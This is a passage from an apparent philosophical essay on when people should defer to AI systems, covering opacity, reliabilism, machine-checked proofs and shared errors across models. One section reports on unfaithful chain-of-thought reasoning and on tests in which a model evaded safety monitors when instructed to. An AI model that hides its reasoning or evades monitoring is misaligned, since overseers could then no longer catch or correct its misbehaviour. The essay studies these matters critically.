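Lange's alternative is to defer by default to a system that has established its superiority, but to withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

- The question is outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is systematically biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
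- The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

He presents this as a total evidence view, but Grundmann could accept nearly all of it. For Grundmann, experts have authority only within their domains, and laypeople lose their reason to defer if they get good evidence that someone isn't an expert. He also lets laypeople consider disagreement among authorities and evidence that the expert lacks, and he adds his own exception for questions on which the same evidence rationally permits more than one answer. Lackey makes a related objection to Raz and Zagzebski: if people should follow an authority except when they have strong evidence that it isn't one, they are already weighing evidence, as the total evidence view recommends.

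The case of the nurse who is right 95% of the time about her ward's drugs doesn't distinguish the two views either. Under Lange's rule, she could count herself as the comparably reliable authority who disagrees. A pre-emptionist would say the chatbot has no authority over her on those questions, because it is no more reliable than she is.

The views differ on what to do once an exception applies. Suppose the woman's father has taken felodipine with grapefruit for a week and feels fine, which is twice as likely if the combination is safe as if it is dangerous. The chatbot, which is right 90% of the time, gave its warning without this information. Under Lange's rule, she should withhold or reconsider deference, but the rule doesn't specify how much the new fact should matter. If she initially thought safe and dangerous equally likely, the odds that the combination is dangerous fall from 9 to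 1 to 4.5 to 1. That is still an 82% chance, so she should keep grapefruit off the list. Lange also suggests giving the system the missing information and asking again, which takes a few seconds with a chatbot. She should describe the week neutrally, though, in case the chatbot tends to tell her what she hopes to hear.

Weighing also helps when authorities disagree. Suppose, as before, that the chatbot is right on 97 out of 100 drug questions and the pharmacist on 94, and that they give opposite answers. Lackey argues that pre-emption is no help here, because it doesn't let people weigh one authority's verdict against the other's. If their errors are independent, the chatbot is about twice as likely to be right as the pharmacist (0.97 × 0.06 to 0.03 × 0.94). That might be enough reason to bet on the chatbot. But if the chatbot's answer is that grapefruit is safe, a one-in-three chance that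 the pharmacist is right is a good reason for her father to give it up, since he can eat something else for breakfast.

When none of the exceptions applies, people should accept the machine's answer on both views, but the views differ on whether to form an opinion first. On the pre-emption view, a nurse doesn't need to form one before she reads the chatbot's answer, because her opinion wouldn't count. On the total evidence view, she has a reason to write hers down first, because the chatbot's answer will probably influence any opinion she forms afterwards, and her agreement will then be very little evidence that the answer is right.

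## Does it matter that nobody can follow its reasoning?

The nurse could find out how often the chatbot was right without finding out how it reached its answers. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if they don't then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) take this to mean that the person can't access and check every step that would justify the result. Opacity therefore depends on the person. A program that prints "hello world" is opaque to most people, but not to an engineer who knows how the processor's circuits work.

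In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) borrow Jenna Burrell's distinction between three sources of opacity. A company may keep a system's workings secret, users may lack the training to understand them, or the system may be too large and complex for anyone to follow. The woman who asked about grapefruit faces all three. Even if the company published everything and she took a degree in computer science, she couldn't trace an answer through billions of settings, and neither could the engineers who built the model. Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque when human limits make it impossible to follow.

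### From opacity to distrust

The argument for withholding trust from opaque systems has three premises:

1. People are justified in believing a computer's result only if someone can check the steps that produced it.
2. Nobody can check the steps that produce a language model's answers.
3. People should not rely on a result that they aren't justified in believing.

Therefore people should not rely on a language model's answers.

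Premise 3 has exceptions, since someone lost in a desert may sensibly follow a doubtful map, but most of the dispute is about the other two. Durán and Formanek reject premise 1. It would count against much of modern science as well as chatbots, because nobody can check every step of a large computer simulation either. Their alternative, computational reliabilism, applies reliabilism to computers. Goldman, who developed reliabilism, illustrates it with an espresso machine. The customer doesn't need to know how the machine works. If it is reliable and makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck.

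Durán and Jongsma apply this to an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that doctors are justified in believing the system's results if it is reliable, and point out that doctors already use MRI scanners whose inner workings they can't fully explain. Human experts are opaque too. A radiologist can't list the steps by which her brain recognised a tumour, and her patients accept the explanation she gives afterwards.

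Someone still has to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek list four kinds of evidence: technical checks of the program and its results, agreement among differently built models, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement. They describe two simulations of a flu epidemic, one that represented individual Italians and one that represented whole populations and the travel between them. Agreement between models is stronger evidence when they work as differently as these two.

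We have less of this evidence for a chatbot than for a good simulation. Nobody wrote down a method for answering questions about grapefruit, so engineers can't check whether the program follows it. Agreement with other chatbots is weaker evidence because they learned from much of the same text. The evidence therefore has to come mostly from the chatbot's record and the opinion of experts. Durán and Formanek also admit that evidence for reliability may itself come from opaque processes, and that they can't say where this chain of justification ends. For drug questions, at least, it can end with people who measured the drug in patients' blood.

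Developers can build a second program to try to explain the first, for example by highlighting the parts of a scan that led to a diagnosis. Durán and Jongsma object that the second program is as opaque as the first, so its output gives users no real reason to think they have understood anything. That seems too strong, because researchers can test an explanation. If they blank out the highlighted area and the diagnosis never changes, the explanation was probably wrong. But a user who trusts the second program because it passed such tests is relying on a track record again, which is what computational reliabilism recommends.

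### What a good record leaves out

In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a program on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. Durán (2025) reports in *Beyond transparency* that it was right about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as a sign that it hadn't merely memorised the photographs. Durán argues that a person's face can't justify believing they are a criminal, however accurate the program is. He thinks reliability also requires sound scientific methods and scrutiny by experts in the subject.

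Accuracy on one set of photographs is weak evidence of accuracy elsewhere. About 40% of the people in the photographs were wanted or convicted. Suppose police used the program on a town of 10,000 people, 100 of them criminals, and it correctly classified 95% of the criminals and 95% of everyone else. It would flag 95 criminals and 495 innocent people, so 84% of those it flagged would be innocent. A reliabilist can therefore reject the program for this use without giving up the idea that reliability justifies belief. But when nobody can follow a system's reasoning, it is harder to find out why it has been accurate so far, and therefore where else it will be accurate.

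Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object that computational reliabilism covers only the machine, although a person has to interpret what it displays. They discuss a robot that helps police search for radioactive material. When its screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may take the door as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same display leads to reliable beliefs in one person and unreliable ones in the other. They also argue that the required level of reliability should rise with the stakes, and that most users will need independent certifiers to judge whether a system meets it. The certifiers need a list of the main design choices and the problems the developers foresee, so some transparency is still necessary, though more for certifiers than for users.

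A more radical objection is that machine learning offers the wrong kind of knowledge to be an authority in medicine. In *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025) follow the philosopher Dylan Popowicz in arguing that doctors have authority because they know how to use a good method of inquiry. They say this method looks for causes, while machine learning finds correlations. They conclude that as long as doctors want to know why something happens, AI can be a useful tool but not an authority. One reply, from Alex John London, is that doctors prescribe lithium to stabilise mood without knowing how it works. Kerasidou and Kerasidou answer that medical scientists don't simply accept such gaps, and keep trying to close them with randomised trials and other research.

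This answer confuses knowing that a treatment works with knowing how it works. A randomised trial can show that lithium helps, because chance decides who gets it, even if the trial doesn't show how. Doctors can't responsibly do without the first kind of knowledge. Suppose a program learns that patients who receive visits from palliative-care nurses often die soon afterwards. It may predict deaths very accurately, but cancelling the visits wouldn't save anyone. The objection is therefore a good one against using a program to guide treatment when it has only learned to predict.

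This argument is much weaker if researchers have run a trial in which some doctors, chosen at random, followed the program's advice and their patients did better. That would be causal evidence for following the advice, even if nobody understood the program. A chatbot's warning about grapefruit also differs from a bare correlation, because it repeats what pharmacologists found about causes. Kerasidou and Kerasidou could say that the authority then belongs to the pharmacologists. Perhaps it does, but the woman has no less reason to believe the warning.

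### Does a model's written reasoning show how it got its answer?

Many models now write out a chain of thought, a text in which they work through a problem before answering. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. An unfaithful chain of thought can still be a good argument for the answer, so the fact that people can follow the text does not by itself undermine premise 2.

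One way to test this is to ask a model the same questions twice, the second time with a hint such as "a professor told me it's B". Suppose the hint reliably switches the model's answer to B on 50 questions, but the written reasoning mentions the professor on only 20 of them. On the other 30, a reader would see an argument for B without learning that the hint had changed the answer. The argument might still be correct, and a reader who could check it would lose nothing. The woman can't check an argument about drugs, so it matters to her whether the chatbot based its answer on the pharmacology or on her hint that she wanted reassurance.

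Developers also have reason to care because they read chains of thought to catch models misbehaving. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its model card reported "a substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the model's chain of thought, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI meant that Astra's written reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did, according to a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concluded that models of this class could evade OpenAI's monitors under adversarial conditions, based mostly on tests in which OpenAI had instructed the model to evade them. OpenAI saw no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and it found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6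 Sol, to violate safety restrictions.

These tests checked for signs of misbehaviour, so they don't measure how faithfully Astra explains an ordinary answer about medicine. It is more worrying for users that, according to Forkast, a related measure of how far the model can control its chain of thought rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in Astra. Readers have less reason to assume that this text records how the model reached its answer if the model can easily reshape it on request.

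Future models may also write down less of their reasoning. Astra uses a looped design, which runs the model's internal state through the same layers repeatedly so that it can do more work between written words. The experts interviewed for Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps, though they did not claim that it necessarily made Astra itself harder to monitor. Premise 2 is therefore still largely true, and future designs may strengthen it.

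### Proofs that a program has checked

People can know that a proof is correct without knowing how a mathematician found it. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, lets a computer check that every step follows from the ones before it. Lean's checker is small enough for experts to examine, so people can trust a proof of any length from any source, even an opaque one. Premise 1 allows for this only if "someone" can be a program and "the steps that produced it" can mean the steps of the proof rather than the computations a model used to find it.

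People can still misunderstand what a checked proof proves. Suppose someone defines a "perfect map" by conditions that contradict each other. No perfect maps exist, so the proof checker Lean will accept a proof that every perfect map needs exactly seven colours, and also a proof that every perfect map needs exactly three. To catch this, someone who understands the subject has to read the definitions and the theorem, though not necessarily the proof.

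Mathematicians have faced this kind of opacity before. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof that four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring countries must differ. They had reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and used a computer to check them. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof-checking program could verify. But people had devised the strategy of the original proof and could explain it; they just couldn't check all the cases by hand.

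OpenAI's recent proofs are harder to understand. On September 8, 2026, the company announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find a solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page proof was technically correct, but James Maynard of Oxford found it "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it.

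A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof doesn't match the one in the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, readers of the paper are studying an argument that the computer never checked. This resembles an unfaithful chain of thought, except that the checked version is public and the mathematical result probably stands.

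On October 6, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given its model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. By late November, about 42% of the main results had been formalised in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

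The rest depended on human review, which soon found mistakes. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after release because a sign error in one invalidated its central argument and a construction that the other two used. The company also revised fourteen others. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought it should have released the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

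Mathematicians' verdicts have depended on what they were judging. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs without a Lean check would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, found only seven relevant, and noted that just one had a formal check. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI rubbish, while Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release had begun a new era for mathematics. These opinions are compatible because a badly written proof can establish an important result.

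Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Those failures matter a great deal when judging an unchecked proof, because readers can't tell from a list of successes how often the model's claimed solutions are wrong. They hardly matter for a theorem that Lean has checked, since the proof is valid regardless. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, had made a similar complaint about ten earlier results, all of which came with Lean proofs. OpenAI had also published a document with those results in which a model "reconstructs how the proof came together" from reasoning that the company kept private, so readers can't compare that account with the original.

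On October 26, the company announced that a model had shown that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, rests on firm mathematical foundations. It withheld even more this time, keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Unlike the obstacle of a model's size, this one would disappear if the company published the proof. Until then, outsiders must rely on the company's word.

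### What is missing when the answer is known to be right

Suppose Lean has checked a theorem and experts have confirmed that its statement means what it should. A mathematician can then know that the theorem is true and use it in other proofs without understanding why it is true. To understand why, she would have to see what the result depends on and what would change if the assumptions were different. The woman is in a similar position if a pharmacist has confirmed the warning about grapefruit. She knows that grapefruit is off the list, but not whether marmalade is. Someone who knew which compounds in grapefruit affect felodipine could ask whether Seville oranges contain them too. (They do.)

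This ability to deal with new cases is a large part of what mathematicians wanted from Navier–Stokes. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem, told NPR that deeper insight into the equations would probably yield "a new toolkit" for complicated fluid flows, which could improve models of turbulence and of lift in aircraft. A bare yes or no doesn't provide that. People could ask the machine about each new case, but they would first have to suspect a problem, as the woman would with marmalade, and the machine would have to be right about that case too.

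The loss may be temporary, because a model's proof is a text that people can study, even though its internal computation may be too large for anyone to follow. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown told NPR that the Navier–Stokes proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing". DuVall (2026) argues in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* that language models can't contribute to a group's understanding, partly because they don't recognise that they depend on other members. Even if that is correct, mathematicians could understand more by studying what a model wrote, as they might from an anonymous letter.

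People also need to explain their decisions to each other. The philosopher Chan, cited in *Artificial intelligence, epistemic authority, and emerging risks in veterinary clinical decision-making*, argues that doctors who can't explain a reliable system's decisions to patients may fail to treat them with proper respect. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors need to explain what the recommended treatments would involve, but not the algorithm. That would answer a patient's questions about side effects and alternatives, but not her question about why the system ranked this treatment first for her. An accurate answer such as "we don't know, but patients who follow its advice live longer" might satisfy her if she is choosing a drug. It would be a poorer answer in ethics or politics, where people may owe each other a different kind of reason.

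Even a certain answer may not settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma imagine a system that correctly detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups accept the prediction and put safety first, so they have to compare reasons the prediction doesn't supply.

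### What is missing when the answer is usually right

Following a system's reasoning can help people notice when it is wrong. Suppose a program calculates drug doses from body weight, and a clerk enters a patient's weight of 154 pounds as 154 kilograms. A doctor who sees only the dose can catch the error only by noticing that the dose is too high. If the screen also shows the weight, she can see at a glance that it is wrong, because the patient in front of her weighs less than half that. She doesn't need to follow the whole calculation to catch this mistake. Designers can often show users a system's assumptions even if nobody can trace its reasoning.

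The review *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* notes that doctors who disagree learn to explain their reasoning and may find each other's errors and blind spots that way. Some of the literature it covers holds that an algorithm can never adequately justify its reasoning. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that medical AI should let practitioners understand how it reaches its recommendations, so that they can decide whether to change their minds and improve their own practice in the process. Unlike an image classifier, a chatbot can at least respond to a doctor's questions. But if the chatbot makes up its reasons after reaching an answer, they may make a wrong answer more convincing without revealing the error.

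People can use a calibrated probability to decide which answers to check first, but not to work out what to look for. An overall success rate is even less helpful. Suppose 95% of the results that Lean has not checked are correct, and a mathematician needs five of them for her proof. If the errors are independent, there is only a 77% chance that all five are correct. But the errors may not be independent, since one wrong sign invalidated three manuscripts. Even an accurate overall success rate would not have identified which three to withdraw.

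## What happens when everyone consults the same machine?

The woman and the nurse each consulted the chatbot alone, but millions of people bring similar questions to the same few chatbots. A shared source can make every user more accurate while making the users as a group more likely to be wrong.

### When each person gains and the group loses

Suppose 101 people vote on yes-or-no questions. Each is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, so the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. Then a machine comes along that is right 90% of the time, and some of the voters start to adopt its answers as their own:

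| Voters who adopt the machine's answer | Average voter is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 74% | 99% |
| 30 | 76% | 94% |
| 40 | 78% | 90% |
| 101 | 90% | 90% |

Every voter who switches becomes more accurate, so switching makes sense for anyone who only wants to be right. The first 20 to switch do the group little harm, because the other 81 can usually outvote them when the machine is wrong. Once 40 have switched, the remaining 61 can almost never do so. The machine has the same effect as the opinion leader in the earlier example. With voters this accurate, its answer decides every vote in a very large group once more than two in seven copy it.

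The example assumes that the 101 people make independent mistakes. The earlier crowd, which shared misleading evidence on one question in ten, could be right at most about 90% of the time, so adopting this machine would not make it less accurate. The example also assumes that somebody counts the votes and acts on the result. If 101 patients each decide what to eat for breakfast, no vote decides the outcome, and adopting the machine cuts the average number of mistaken patients from about 30 to about 10.

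People treat agreement as evidence even when nobody votes. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, a 60 to 41 split among the independent voters makes the majority's answer about ten million times as likely as the other. If all 101 voters copied the machine, their unanimous answer is only nine times as likely as the other, the same as if the machine had given it alone. Anyone who didn't know the voters had copied the machine would be far too confident in their answer. The woman could make this mistake if she rang the pharmacist to check the chatbot's warning and the pharmacist looked it up on the same chatbot.

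A shared source also concentrates mistakes on the same people. Suppose three banks each wrongly turn down 10% of creditworthy applicants. If they judge independently, only one creditworthy applicant in 1,000 is turned down by all three. If they use the same program, all three turn down the same one in ten, although each bank is as accurate as before. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed such cases in 2021 under the name "algorithmic monoculture". The result, as summarised in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026), is that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

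When every firm rejects the same applicant, they may all be right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. But firms that ranked everyone perfectly would all interview the same quarter and leave out the other 75%. The harm comes from rejections caused by a shared error, and the exclusion rate doesn't distinguish these from other rejections.

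### Does it help to use different chatbots?

If the 101 voters each consulted a different model, and the models made different mistakes, the voters would regain much of what they lost. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard called Helm. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, 349 models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

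Models from the same company were more alike, as one would expect, but more accurate models were also more alike, even when they came from different companies. The best chatbots to ask for a second opinion may therefore also be the ones most likely to repeat each other's mistakes. This similarity also affects developers who use one model to mark another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that the marking model overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked as correct the mistakes it would have made itself.

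Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes the forecasting platform Metaculus had already recorded. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of sources, the three models count as about 1.2 independent ones (Spiro gives 1.3).

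Part of that correlation arises because the models' forecasts are scored against the same unpredictable events, not because the models are alike. If one forecaster answered every question with 40% and another answered every question with 60%, their errors would have a correlation of exactly 1, because both would be too low whenever an event happened and too high whenever it didn't. The errors of people forecasting the same events would be somewhat correlated for the same reason. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but took that range from earlier research instead of measuring it on these questions.

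*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether mixing models helps. Small models answered questions about common misconceptions. Ten copies of one model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a simulated market of 40 copies was no more accurate than a single copy. The error correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Mixing models therefore helped, but at a correlation of 0.40, ten models would be worth only about 2.2 independent forecasters, and no number of models would be worth more than 2.5.

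They also found that a likely cause is training on people's preferences between answers. This training raised the error correlation among copies of one larger model from 0.47 to 0.75, but it also raised the model's accuracy from 68% to 78%, which is much the same trade-off as with the 101 voters. The workshop paper used only one set of questions, and these were about misconceptions, where one would most expect models to share errors. Still, the correlation rose in all three pairs of models that they compared before and after this training.

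Other shared mistakes come from gaps in the data. Suppose several lenders train their models on the same 1,000 records, and one creditworthy person in 1,000 belongs to a group with unusual finances. There is a 37% chance that the records include nobody from that group, in which case every lender's model may reject everyone in it. Cohen and colleagues prove that in cases like this, clever training can't replace additional data. With 5,000 records, the chance of missing the group falls below 1%. A language model trained on no text from some community has a similar problem, whichever company built it.

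### Similar models or hard questions?

Kim and colleagues judged models to be unusually alike if they agreed more than random guessing would predict. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), one of whom also worked on the earlier paper, point out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that this comparison ignores how hard each question is. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and two models are each right on 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones, with no connection between their mistakes on any given question. Both will be wrong on about 15% of questions, because most of their mistakes are on the hard half. Multiplying their overall error rates (0.3 × 0.3) would predict only 9%.

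To allow for this, Jo and colleagues used a statistical method from exam research that gives each question a difficulty and each test-taker an ability. On the Helm data, most of the unexplained agreement vanished, and some turned slightly negative. Some remained on the Hugging Face data, where the models fell into two groups that seemed to reflect who had built them more than which subjects they were good at.

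However, the method can't distinguish a hard question from one on which the models share a false belief, because it counts a question as hard when most of the models get it wrong. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models looked almost unrelated, and their similarity appeared only when the analysis included other companies' models. The models in the Helm result may therefore be close to independent once we allow for difficulty, or they may be so alike that the data can't reveal it. Jo and colleagues also prove that an analyst who allows for enough hidden factors can explain away any correlation.

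The cause of shared mistakes matters less to someone who just wants a second opinion. In the example with easy and hard questions, two models that agree on a yes-or-no question are right 78% of the time, compared with 84% if their mistakes were spread evenly over the questions. The user doesn't know which questions are hard, so she should give their agreement less weight even if neither model learned anything from the other. The cause matters more to someone trying to reduce those mistakes, because more varied training might correct a shared false belief but wouldn't make a hard question easy.

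### Questions with many good answers

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 requests that have no single right answer, repeating each request 50 times. They compared the responses using embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarities between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word, and models from DeepSeek and OpenAI used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

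*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these numbers need a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with pairs of responses to different requests, which score about 0.1. But two responses to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues looked at such pairs with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. *Artificial Hivemind* now describes its comparison as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

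Neither paper compares the models with people. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, about 80% of the responses used a river. That is a narrow range, but the comparison goes back to Heraclitus, and many people might choose it too. Schaeffer's team tried to collect a small set of human answers but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Kim and colleagues do cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that on creative tasks, models' responses were much more similar to one another than people's were.

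Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether users could get more variety by rewording the request. When they told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the embeddings spread out a lot. Among responses whose main idea they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas did not clearly rise, and they didn't measure whether the new metaphors were any good. A company could add such an instruction for everyone, so that users wouldn't have to think of it themselves.

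### Do people's own judgements converge?

Similar answers from AI models do the most damage if people adopt them. Spiro looked for this effect in human forecasts on 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but no more than one would expect from people learning what was going to happen.

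This is weak evidence that people's forecasts were unaffected. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The second set of forecasts came from early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and the models that Spiro used to measure its influence did not exist yet. Metaculus users also forecast much better than those models did, so the users had little reason to defer to them. People who know less than a chatbot are more likely to defer to it.

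Spiro found a hint that the models' biases came from people. Before ChatGPT, human forecasters tended to overestimate the same kinds of events that the models did, with a correlation of 0.87 across five categories. On technology questions, both overestimated by about 0.25 on average. With only five categories, this could be luck (p = 0.053), and the shared outcomes may have raised this correlation too. If the correlation is real, someone with a common human bias who consults a model will tend to have that bias confirmed.

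Experiments on groups show how influence can help individuals without helping the group. Take the three people who guessed that a jar of 12 sweets held 6, 12 and 15. Suppose they learn that their average is 11, and each moves halfway towards it. Their guesses are now 8.5, 11.5 and 13. The average squared error has fallen from 15 to 4.5, but the mean is still 11, so the group is no more accurate, though it looks more certain because its members agree more closely.

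In an experiment described in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six repeated an estimate after seeing the others' answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8. But just seeing other people's predictions can also reduce diversity and make the group less accurate, according to Spiro, who cites a 2011 report by Lorenz and colleagues that social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowds. The danger is greatest when the crowd starts out biased, according to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, because people then move towards the common values and may agree on an answer far from the truth.

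Other studies have reached conflicting conclusions. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four data sets covering 2,885 people and concluded that the effect depends on both how centralised the influence is and how the first guesses were distributed. A chatbot that everyone consults is about as central as a source can be. Suppose its estimate is 18 sweets and the three people each move halfway towards that, raising their mean from 11 to 14.5. Their error grows from 1 to 2.5 if the jar holds 12 sweets, but shrinks from 9 to 5.5 if it holds 20.

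### Narrower writing and science

Writers face a similar trade-off. Schaeffer and colleagues cite Padmakumar and He (2024), who found that writing with a model trained to follow instructions made people's texts less diverse in content. Doshi and Hauser (2024) reported that generative AI made individual writers more creative but made their stories less diverse as a group. Someone who reads only one story benefits, but an editor choosing the best of 100 may be worse off, because 100 variations on one idea give her fewer chances of finding something exceptional.

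For *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues searched 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences for research that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But batches of AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than batches of other papers, again measured with embeddings, and led to 22% less engagement between scientists. Hao and colleagues think AI draws researchers towards topics with plenty of data.

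Hao and colleagues describe this as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study, which is a stronger claim than their comparison supports. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and they may cover less ground because AI works best on certain problems, while other scientists go on studying everything else. Ambitious scientists may also be quicker to adopt AI and to choose popular topics, although AI users still published more and were cited more when compared with scientists who had similar early careers. Most of the AI papers used machine learning from before chatbots, such as programs that classify images. The study is therefore evidence about the effects of a popular tool, but only indirect evidence about what happens when scientists ask a chatbot which problem to work on.

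### Settling too early

A community can also go wrong by sharing good evidence too freely. The philosopher Kevin Zollman built computer models of scientists who repeatedly choose between two methods, one slightly better than the other. Each scientist uses the method that looks better, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. Communities in which everyone saw all the results settled on a method faster than communities with fewer connections, but they chose the worse method more often. They could not correct the mistake because once everyone had dropped the better method, no one was collecting the results that could show it was better.

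Suppose an old treatment works for 50% of patients and a new one, though nobody knows this yet, works for 60%. Five clinics each try the new treatment on 10 patients. If each clinic looks only at its own results and gives up when fewer than five patients recover, it has a 17% chance of wrongly giving up. The chance that all five do so is about 1 in 8,000. Now suppose the clinics pool their results from the start and all give up together if fewer than 25 of the 50 patients recover. They then have a nearly 6% chance of abandoning the better treatment. The pooled evidence is more reliable than any one clinic's, but a single unlucky result now ends the testing everywhere. When the clinics work separately, though, on average nearly one of the five goes back to the worse treatment, at least until it hears from the others.

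Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 reported finding no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. The idea was correct, but researchers did not take it up again until the 1980s. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor later showed that the effect in Zollman's models appears mainly when the problem is hard, for example when a small community with little data is comparing nearly equal methods. Many scientific communities may not be in that position.

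A chatbot that gives every doctor the same reading of the latest evidence connects them as closely as Zollman's fully connected scientists. In principle, it could instead advise some clinics to keep testing the treatment that looks worse. But their patients would be taking a risk for other people's benefit, as patients do in a clinical trial, and a chatbot designed to give each user the best answer for that user won't give that advice.

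### When disagreement is worth its cost

A defender of deference can point out that agreement does no harm when the machine is right. If everyone comes to believe that grapefruit is dangerous with felodipine, nobody is worse off because no one dissents. But if people know only that the machine is right more often than any rival, and still sometimes wrong, then once they all follow it, they have no disagreements to show them where it is wrong.

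Keeping that disagreement makes individuals less accurate. When people estimate a quantity, Page's identity implies that the group gains from this only if diversity rises by more than the average squared error does. Suppose everyone adopts a machine's estimate, which has a squared error of 9, so the group's squared error is also 9. People working alone with an average squared error of 36 would do better as a group only if their diversity were more than 27. They would also have to average their estimates and use the result, because people who acted on their own estimates would, on average, do much worse than the machine.

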